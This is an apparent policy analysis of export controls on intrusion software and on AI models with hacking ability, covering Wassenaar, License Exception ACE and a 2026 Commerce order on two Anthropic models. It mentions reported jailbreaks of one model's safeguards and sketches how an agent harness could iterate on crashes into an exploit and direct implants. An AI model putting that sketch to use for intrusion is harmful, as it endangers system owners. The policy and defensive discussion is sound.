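In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed that year. Hinck (2018), who followed the negotiations for the legal analysis site Lawfare, gives this account in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Before an experts' meeting in September, Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016) urged the governments, in the Microsoft paper *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, to state publicly what problem they were trying to solve. They suggested that the governments could then write a new control with the help of security specialists, though replacing the definition might take several years. In December the American negotiators, by then joined by technical experts, failed to persuade the other 40 states even to narrow the wording. Wassenaar changes its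 lists only by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the change.

Lawmakers from both parties pressed the new Trump administration to try again, and the states agreed on new text on 6 December 2017. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher and one of the delegation's technical experts, said in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy* that definitions took up 90 per cent of the work, because governments did not agree even on whether "technology" included software. The delegates eventually accepted exemptions that depend on what the user is doing. Arms control officials dislike this approach, known as "end-use decontrol", because they think it is too easy to get around, but Moussouris said that detailed, real examples won them over. To explain why the exemptions mattered, she cited WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that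 spread around the world in 2017. Responders to such an attack send the attackers' own technology across borders faster than any licensing office could process applications.

### What the 2017 text fixed

The first change substituted "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with" in the entries on equipment and software. The entries no longer seem to cover a malware sandbox that only communicates with the malware it is testing. They still cover an automatic exploit generator, because they still include "generation", and they still cover a penetration-testing product that delivers exploits and then controls the compromised machines.

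The second change excluded vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the entries on technology. Disclosure means finding, reporting or analysing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Dullien's story about Elbonia could now explain a browser flaw to its American maker without a licence, and the officers would lose their leverage over him. The exclusion does not cover two researchers comparing notes on a general method of attack, because neither is responsible for a fix. It does not cover tools either. If a researcher sends a vendor a written explanation and an exploit generator, the exclusion covers the explanation, but the entry on software may still apply to the generator.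 Governments kept the right to check that people who relied on the exclusion were entitled to it.

A third change exempted basic software updates from the software entry. To qualify, the software must be designed only for updating, must run only with the authorisation of the receiving system's owner or administrator, and must not leave intrusion software or a controlled tool behind. The exemption probably helps with a case McGuire had raised, in which outside firms use exploits to patch programs whose makers have gone out of business. It also made the owner's permission part of the control. The definition of intrusion software, which depends on what the program's maker intended, did not change.

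### License Exception ACE, step by step

BIS took almost four more years to put the new text into American law. Its October 2021 rule, effective in March 2022, kept a broad licence requirement but added License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lifts the requirement for most sales. The rule also dropped the special presumption against zero-day capabilities. *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, a page in the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, gives the version of the exception in force in August 2026, which dates from May 2022. An exporter can work through it in four steps.

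1. **Item.** Check whether the item is on the control list at all. Published software and know-how are outside the regulations, and so is technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A tool with certain encryption functions belongs under the encryption entries, which have their own exception.
2. **Destination.** ACE does not cover countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, which the United States lists for supporting terrorism or keeps under embargo.
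3. **End user.** ACE generally excludes governments of countries in Groups D:1 to D:5, which BIS treats as posing various security risks. Private buyers are excluded only if they are in D:1 or D:5, and there are exceptions for banks and other financial firms, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies.
4. **Use.** ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has "reason to know", that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

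Suppose an American company wants to sell a penetration-testing program to a private security firm in Israel. The software entry covers the program because it sends exploits to target machines and controls the ones it breaks into. The company does not publish the program, which has none of the encryption functions that would move it to another entry. Israel is not in Group E. BIS placed it in D:2, D:3 and D:4 in 2021, but that would matter only if the buyer were a government. The buyer has contracts showing that its clients agreed to the tests, and the seller has no reason to doubt them. The company can therefore ship the program without applying for a licence.

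Small changes to the sale alter the answer. This table uses the country groups that BIS gave in 2021.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An Israeli government ministry | Yes | It is a government end user in a Group D country |
| Israel's national incident response team, for dealing with an attack | No | ACE makes an exception for such teams in Israel, Cyprus and Taiwan |
| A private security firm in Cyprus | Yes | Cyprus is in D:5 |
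| A bank in Cyprus | No | Banks get favourable treatment |
| The original Israeli firm, when the seller has reason to know it will break into strangers' phones | Yes | The phones' owners have not agreed |

The last step applies to friendly governments too. Police usually plant spyware on a suspect's phone without the owner's authorisation, and ACE does not mention court orders. A company selling a product like FinSpy to a government outside Group D would therefore seem to need a licence, while a company selling the same government a testing tool for use on its own network would not. This distinction is much closer to what the 2013 drafters wanted than anything in their definition, but an exporter still has to start with that definition to find out whether the item is on the list.

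ACE also eases the laboratory problem that Bratus described. Its restriction on private users in D:1 and D:5 does not apply to deemed exports, so a student's nationality matters far less, unless the student is from a Group E country or acting for a restricted government.

BIS predicted that the rule would add 170 licence applications a year across all companies, compared with the 1,000 new licences that Symantec alone had expected to need under the 2015 proposal. Neither figure is reliable. BIS had no shipping data for the new entries and extrapolated from general trade statistics. It put the total paperwork cost at $2,520 a year, allowing about half an hour for each application. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complicated. BIS answered that no commenter had supplied better data, but its cost estimate left out the time companies would spend working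 out whether they needed a licence.

### The revisions of May 2022

The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, and BIS published its replies and revisions in the Federal Register (2022). It rearranged the restrictions, whose double negatives had confused several people, and listed examples of government end users. The list includes utilities, transport operators and arms sellers in which a government owns at least 25 per cent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. BIS also corrected a drafting mistake that had allowed exporters to send "digital artifacts" (traces of an intrusion found on a computer) to anyone in Israel, Cyprus or Taiwan. BIS had intended the exception for government users to let only police and courts investigating an incident receive them.

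The most important revision closed a loophole that let exporters avoid ACE's test for unauthorised use by adding encryption to a hacking tool. The exporter could then move the tool to the encryption entries, whose exception had no such test. BIS copied the test into that exception and applied it to penetration tools, automated vulnerability analysis tools and code-breaking items.

BIS rejected some other requests. One company warned that firms would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters, who report flaws for rewards. BIS agreed that firms would sometimes have to check, but thought the security benefit justified it. Other commenters wanted the exclusions to cover work that prevents incidents and routine sharing of exploits between researchers. BIS believed that much of this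 activity needed no licence and offered to say so in guidance, but it did not change the regulation. It also declined to write special guidance on when a seller has "reason to know" of unauthorised use.

### Effects on defenders and on the spyware trade

Security firms welcomed the 2017 changes but did not consider the problem solved. Symantec's Bill Wright told CyberScoop that the changes dealt with "some of the most egregious impacts", but that the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad. Hinck had a related concern about legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response. ACE later removed the need for a licence in many such cases, though the tools stayed on the list. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022) predicted that the final rule would have little effect on most companies' daily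 business, but warned that working through the rules could cause damaging delays for a company that had just been attacked.

The documented harms to defenders date from before the rewrite. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers demonstrate new exploits so that vendors can fix the flaws. The company said it could see no quick and clear way to handle licences during the contest. According to McGuire, Japan had written broad exemptions for almost every kind of security product and research, but these evidently did not give Hewlett-Packard's lawyers enough certainty in the time they had. Goodwin and colleagues cite a British student who restricted part of a dissertation on getting past a Microsoft security tool. Moussouris reported self-censorship even in the United States, where no rule was yet in force. These harms were real, but much smaller than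 the collapse in vulnerability reporting that some critics predicted. More than half of the flaws that outsiders reported to VMware in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries, many of which had already adopted the controls.

There is little sign that the controls reduced spyware sales in their first few years. McGuire described how FinFisher's owner, Gamma, opened and closed subsidiaries in several EU countries and the British Virgin Islands, apparently in part to avoid export controls. FinFisher's sellers were still exhibiting at a Paris arms fair. Goodwin and colleagues found that some governments had issued few or no licences for the controlled products, which suggests they were hardly enforcing the rule. In January 2018, Hinck reported continuing revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Israel, which is outside Wassenaar but adopts its lists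 under domestic law, tried to define intrusion software more strictly in 2016, then loosened its licensing a few months later.

None of this evidence compares sales before and after the controls. McGuire and the Microsoft employees were also arguing against the control. All of the evidence predates the American rule, so it cannot show whether ACE's use test works. It does suggest that better drafting would not have been enough, because the 2013 text plainly covered Hacking Team's product and the Italian authorities licensed it anyway.

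## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models through a private letter that took effect immediately, while other officials were still working out how to define a dangerous model. The American rule on intrusion software, by contrast, took effect only after years of public debate.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

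In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls a model a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold, but it does not set the threshold. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and decide where the threshold should lie. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other security and science officials.

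By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would receive the model before the public, so the public could wait more than 30 days.

The order also treats covered models as defensive tools. It requires agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain the models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

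### The letter of 12 June

Ten days into the 60-day period, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two models to foreigners. Mythos 5, the stronger one, was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme. Fable 5 was a weaker version that Anthropic had released to the public that week, with safeguards meant to block most help with hacking.

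The order came as an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

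The letter cited two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
- An existing export regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considered both uses new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. The firm accepted, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

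The letter probably does not contradict the text of the executive order, although critics say it breaks the order's promise not to create licensing. That promise limits only the section on frontier models, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers. To bind the whole government, a "no licensing" clause would have to be written more broadly, and probably in a statute.

Anthropic also had no stated standard to meet. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against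 one standard. They also asked what would get the control lifted, who would decide, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that Lutnick's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

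Other reports trace the decision to Amazon. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says Amazon and other companies had warned of "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took its researchers' findings to the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

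Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company did not claim the safeguards were perfect, and expected someone to eventually find such a method.

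In a third account, officials feared that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the concern with the company. Hoefer also mentions a security researcher who saw the work behind the jailbreak report and considered it ordinary defensive research.

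A ban on foreign users makes much more sense as a response to foreign espionage than to a jailbreak, which would work just as well for an American criminal. The outcome of the dispute suggests that the jailbreak mattered more. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added guardrails against the risk that Amazon's researchers had found. The reported terms did not include nationality checks on users.

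### What defenders lost, and the open letter

On Sunday 14 June, security leaders published a letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Two days later it had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

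The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. They argued that programmers and security teams needed AI to fix flaws in new code and decades of old code before adversaries found them. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce what Fable had done. They wanted future rules to be made through a democratic process with advice from industry and academia. They also wanted open enforcement that gave companies time to fix problems, Defense One (2026) reported.

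Two of these arguments are in tension. If several other models could do what Fable did, the ban denied attackers very little, but defenders could also have switched to those models. Fable's safeguards were so strict that security people joked about them on launch day, which must have limited its use for security work even before the ban. Stamos himself said that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug.

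The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, so the other models on the letter's list were not full substitutes. Mythos 5's users were defenders Anthropic had already vetted. They lost access for two weeks or more because of a problem reported mainly in a different product with different users. Nobody has established how many flaws stayed unpatched as a result.

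The shutdown also affected many organisations outside security. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier, with no published criteria for restoring it. The article says the shutdown lasted 19 days, counting to 1 July.

### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the government's concerns and that certain trusted partners could have the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.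 Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to require licences again, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed off because the letter did not mention it. The more capable model came back first, which seems odd if the aim was to control capability. Officials may have trusted a list of known users more than safeguards on a public product.

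Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Under the new safeguards, an older model, Opus 4.8, would take over some routine tasks from Fable 5, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Some users complained within days that Fable had got worse. Debugging is close to the work defenders do when they look for flaws and fix them, so the end of the ban restored only part of what defenders had lost.

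The restoration also ended the one known court challenge by a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. Within two weeks of the June letter, it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, asking the court to cancel the directive and bar its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm representing Legion. The court therefore never decided whether either legal ground was sound, and Commerce could rely on both again.

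### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the announcement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

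The government issued no order to OpenAI and named no threshold that GPT-5.6 had passed. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the request worked because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the two episodes amount to licensing without a licensing law. OpenAI's motives can only be inferred. The company described the limited release as a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability. But a developer in its position could not know what would happen if it refused, so "voluntary" is a weak description of the arrangement.

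The wait was short, but it nearly delayed some useful defensive work. Calif found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol less than four weeks after the go-ahead. Calif might have got early access anyway, because OpenAI was paying for the audit, but a security firm without a sponsor would have had to wait.

### The framework nobody outside could read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. They did not intend to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

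Most of what is known about the definition comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. They told the outlet, for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model must meet three conditions:

- It is closed-source, meaning that the developer has not released it for others to download and run.
- It has state-of-the-art capabilities.
- It poses national security risks.

The framework does not clearly define the second or third condition. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model could drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is as useful to an attacker as before. "National security risks" is circular, because the definition is supposed to settle which models pose those risks. The classified benchmark may fill in the missing details, but developers know only what officials choose to tell them about it.

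The exclusion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering covering these models too.

The remaining terms concern the review itself. Officials would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. They asked companies to submit versions close to release, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

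Groups outside the process have had little success in seeing the text of the framework. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued federal agencies over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Organisations as different as Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

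Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favours the large companies that officials briefed. A start-up can't design a model to stay below a threshold, or budget for a review, if it doesn't know what triggers one.

### Speed and secrecy against published rules

The best argument for acting quickly is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Hoefer, who leans towards a published standard, concedes that a government waiting for proof may act too late. Ordinary rule-making is also very slow, and the American intrusion software rule took eight years. Just Security adds that Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

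Officials have offered less in defence of secrecy. The White House official said the government does not have to "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. The case for classifying the benchmark itself is stronger, since published test tasks could let developers train for the test and show foreign services which attacks American officials fear most. But that does not justify hiding how long a review lasts or how to contest its result.

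De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts pre-release review and some classification. The article contains five questions about the framework, with a proposed answer to each.

| Question | What the public knew by autumn 2026 | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Three conditions, as reported by Axios, two of them undefined | Publish the types of capability and the standard of evidence, and keep the tests secret |
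| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions | Set a maximum, then allow release unless officials invoke a legal power and explain why |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it, by De Mooy's count, with no published criteria | Publish the criteria |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | No published route | Give written reasons and an appeal to a different authority |
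| What will the public learn? | The order requires no publication | Publish yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

Export law already uses public thresholds for other goods. De Mooy points to encryption and computer hardware, where the government publishes a key length or a performance figure but keeps its own assessments classified. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker route for AI. Once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, so every developer could see at what point a model raises concern.

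Publishing a draft also improves its wording, as the comments on BIS's 2015 proposal showed. In 2026, three of the companies that the framework would regulate commented on the draft, but the security researchers most likely to find drafting mistakes could not read it.

Most of De Mooy's proposals would not have delayed the June letter, because reasons, appeals and statistics can follow an emergency order. The exception is release by default, which would let a developer release a dangerous model if officials missed the deadline, unless they invoked some other legal power. It is unclear whether export law gives them one. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release, and both want legislation to govern how. The Center wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review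 and possibly a congressional override.

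## Choosing what to control: weights, access, agents, outputs or conduct

The June 2026 letter named two products, so Commerce never had to define what kind of thing needs a licence. A rule for all developers needs that definition, and different choices put the burden on different people. The rule could cover a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. It could instead cover remote access to a model running on someone else's computers, or the whole agent, including its harness and tools. Other options are to cover outputs such as exploits, or only the act of breaking into a computer without permission.

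| Object of control | Who must comply | How anyone would notice a breach | What the rule misses | Defenders it burdens most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers, and anyone else holding a copy | Audits and security logs, or a stolen copy turning up | Use of a hosted model; models already published | Foreign firms that must run a model on their own machines because their code is secret |
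| Remote access | The developer or cloud company that runs the model | Identity checks and logs of requests | Downloaded models; users with false identities | Foreign maintainers and security staff |
| Whole agent | Whoever joins the model to its tools, often the user | Inspection of products on sale; very little for private tools | Harnesses that attackers write themselves | Makers and users of penetration-testing agents |
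| Outputs | Anyone who sends an exploit or explains one | Usually only after someone has used it | Exploits that an agent writes where it will use them | Researchers and vendors who exchange proofs of concept |
| Unauthorised intrusion | The intruder | The victim detects it and investigators trace it | Attackers out of reach of the law; agents that nobody told to break in | Testers whose permission turns out to be unclear |

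### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried to control weights once. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the US export control list in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories if they met security conditions. For most other buyers, BIS would refuse a licence by default. The rule also applied to foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

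BIS had good reasons for controlling model weights. A model without them produces nonsense, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips, whose export the United States already restricted. Anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. A thief can also copy them and send them anywhere instantly, so a single leak may be impossible to reverse.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS showed how to count them for a simple model. Processing one item of training data takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with N weights trained on D items therefore needs roughly 6ND operations. A developer can calculate before training starts that a model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), will need just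 over 10²⁶ operations.

An obvious way to get around the count is to train a small model on the output of a large one, so the rule covered that too. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. But compute is a crude test of hacking ability. A large model trained mostly on legal documents could need a licence while a smaller one trained intensively on exploits would not. Fine-tuning, which is further training to improve a finished model at particular tasks, counted towards the compute total, but a short round of it would barely change that total.

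The exclusions matter more for cyber policy than the threshold does. The entry left out:

- weights that the developer had published;
- models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher;
- closed models that needed less training compute than it would take to match the best published model.

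(BIS's explanation of the rule mistakenly gives the first figure in the second exclusion as 2 × 10²⁵.) So anyone could have taken a published model, fine-tuned it for hacking and exported the result without a licence. BIS accepted this for the time being because it judged that published models did more good than harm. It mentioned small research groups working on defences against cyberattacks among those who benefit.

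Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The government's regulatory agenda had described that final rule as rescinding portions of the Diffusion Rule. In May, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect until Commerce finishes repealing it. In August 2026, the entry for "model weights" in BIS's *Part 772*, the official list of export definitions, still referred readers to 4E091, the control on weights.

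Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, doubts that most controls on AI software would work. The Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce later cited in the June letter, directs officials to weigh three things before controlling an emerging technology: its development abroad, the effect of a control on American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that any AI controls should be narrow. The argument is persuasive for models with published rivals, because attackers can use those instead. It is less persuasive for the few closed models that nobody else can match, because preventing theft of their weights could deny attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. However, the protection against theft would come from the security conditions attached to an export licence, and a government could impose those conditions without an export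 rule.

### When using a model counts as an export

The Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on people who use a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. That fitted BIS's earlier advice, which it had given in three advisory opinions, its published answers to exporters' questions:

- In 2009 it advised that renting out computing power is a service. A provider exports nothing merely by letting a foreign customer run calculations on its machines.
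- In 2011 it added that a cloud company needs no deemed-export licence for foreign employees who maintain those machines, because the company is not the exporter of its customers' data.
- In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to software that foreign customers use online without downloading it.

Suppose a programmer in Brazil asks a model hosted in Virginia to check some code. Under the reasoning of these opinions, the developer has not exported the model, because the weights never leave Virginia. But the answer crosses the border, and if it explains how to write an exploit, it could be controlled know-how. The point about exploits is an inference, since the opinions predate models that could write such an answer.

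The June 2026 letter departed from this advice by requiring a licence for foreigners' use of hosted models. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority for such controls by letting it regulate foreigners' access to restricted items over a network. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips that they could not legally buy. Under the bill, officials would still have to decide which models and which abilities require a licence.

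On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or API. The Diffusion Rule made the same distinction. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

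A rule based on where a model's weights are held makes sense for keeping control of a valuable model, but much less sense for preventing hacking, because an attacker can get the same exploit from a hosted model as from a downloaded one. However, a company that hosts a model can read suspicious requests, keep logs and close accounts, which nobody can do for a copy on an attacker's own server.

That makes remote access the most enforceable of the five objects, at least for closed models. The June letter's weakness was that it decided access by nationality. Flaws in widely used software affect every country, and the people who maintain that software live all over the world. A rule that denied access to foreign maintainers would protect some American systems from foreign attackers but leave flaws in the code those systems run. The Diffusion Rule was more careful. It did not require licences for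 foreign employees of companies based in the United States or its partners, whereas the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

### Why the harness matters

The same model can do very different things in different harnesses. For example, what it does with the PHP source code that Calif audited might depend on the harness. A rule about weights or access treats the model as equally dangerous wherever it runs.

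In an ordinary chat, the model might identify a bug in which PHP cleans up a half-built list as though it were complete, and suggest a fix. Someone would still have to find out whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

A model in a harness that runs PHP on a test machine can try inputs and adjust them after each crash. After enough rounds, the agent may have an exploit. Repeated trials can help solve problems like AndrewMohawk's difficulty with memory addresses, which differ from one server to the next.

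Finally, if someone gives the agent a list of internet addresses, some stolen passwords, and a server that sends orders to programs planted on other people's machines, it could then attempt something like the firewall campaign that Dream described, with the same weights as in the earlier cases.

This is a good argument for controlling the agent as a whole, but most of a harness is ordinary code. Defenders also need the loop, the memory and the ability to run a program to check whether a flaw is serious or a patch works, and attackers can write these parts themselves or have a model write them. A rule defined by autonomy or tool use would cover millions of harmless programs. A rule limited to harnesses that direct planted programs on compromised machines would affect far fewer people, because hardly anyone apart from penetration testers has a lawful reason to use one.

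It may also be unclear who would have to comply, because one company may train the model, another may write the harness, and a customer may combine them and supply the passwords. American export law can cover such combinations. BIS defines a "system" as any combination of parts, equipment or software that work together to perform a function, and entry 4A005 controls systems specially designed to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software. But the entry controls a component only if it was specially designed or modified for those purposes. A company could therefore sell a general-purpose model outside this control and let the buyer assemble the agent.

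### An AI agent under today's American entries

The American list already has two entries that bear on agents, both descended from the 2013 Wassenaar text:

- 4D004 covers software that a developer has "specially designed or modified" to generate or deliver intrusion software, or to exercise "command and control" over it.
- 4E001.c covers technology, meaning know-how, for developing intrusion software. It does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

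Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing agent to a private security firm in Germany. It sends four files: a general-purpose model, a copy of that model fine-tuned to write exploits, a harness, and an exploit that the agent wrote during a trial. The harness directs implants, which are programs planted on a compromised machine that take orders from outside. The exploit gets past memory protections and runs the agent's commands on a web server. Nobody has published any of these files, and none has encryption functions that would move it to the encryption entries. (A real harness of this kind might well encrypt its traffic, so an exporter would have to check.)

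4D004 applies only to software, and it is unclear whether either model qualifies. BIS has described AI models as software programs, but the Diffusion Rule put weights in the part of the list reserved for technology, so an exporter could argue that weights on their own never fall under 4D004. Weights packaged with the code that runs them are probably better read as software, and the rest of this example assumes that reading.

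Whether 4D004 covers a general-purpose model depends on the words "specially designed". Under BIS's definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry describes. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, whose signal could in principle set off an explosive. The opener is not specially designed for detonation because it lacks the long range and advanced encoding that detonating equipment needs. A general-purpose model seems similar, because it writes exploits with the same skill it uses for all other code. 4D004 therefore probably doesn't cover it, however good its exploits are.

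The inference is weaker if the developer deliberately trained the model on exploits as one skill among many. The definition releases software developed for general purposes, but the exporter must prove that purpose with documents from the time of development, so the outcome could depend on training and marketing plans.

4E001.c depends on the meaning of technology, which BIS defines as information "necessary" for developing something, and has no "specially designed" test. People wrote intrusion software long before these models existed, so it is hard to call a general-purpose model necessary for developing it. This is also an inference, and an official who read "necessary" as "very useful" would reach the opposite conclusion.

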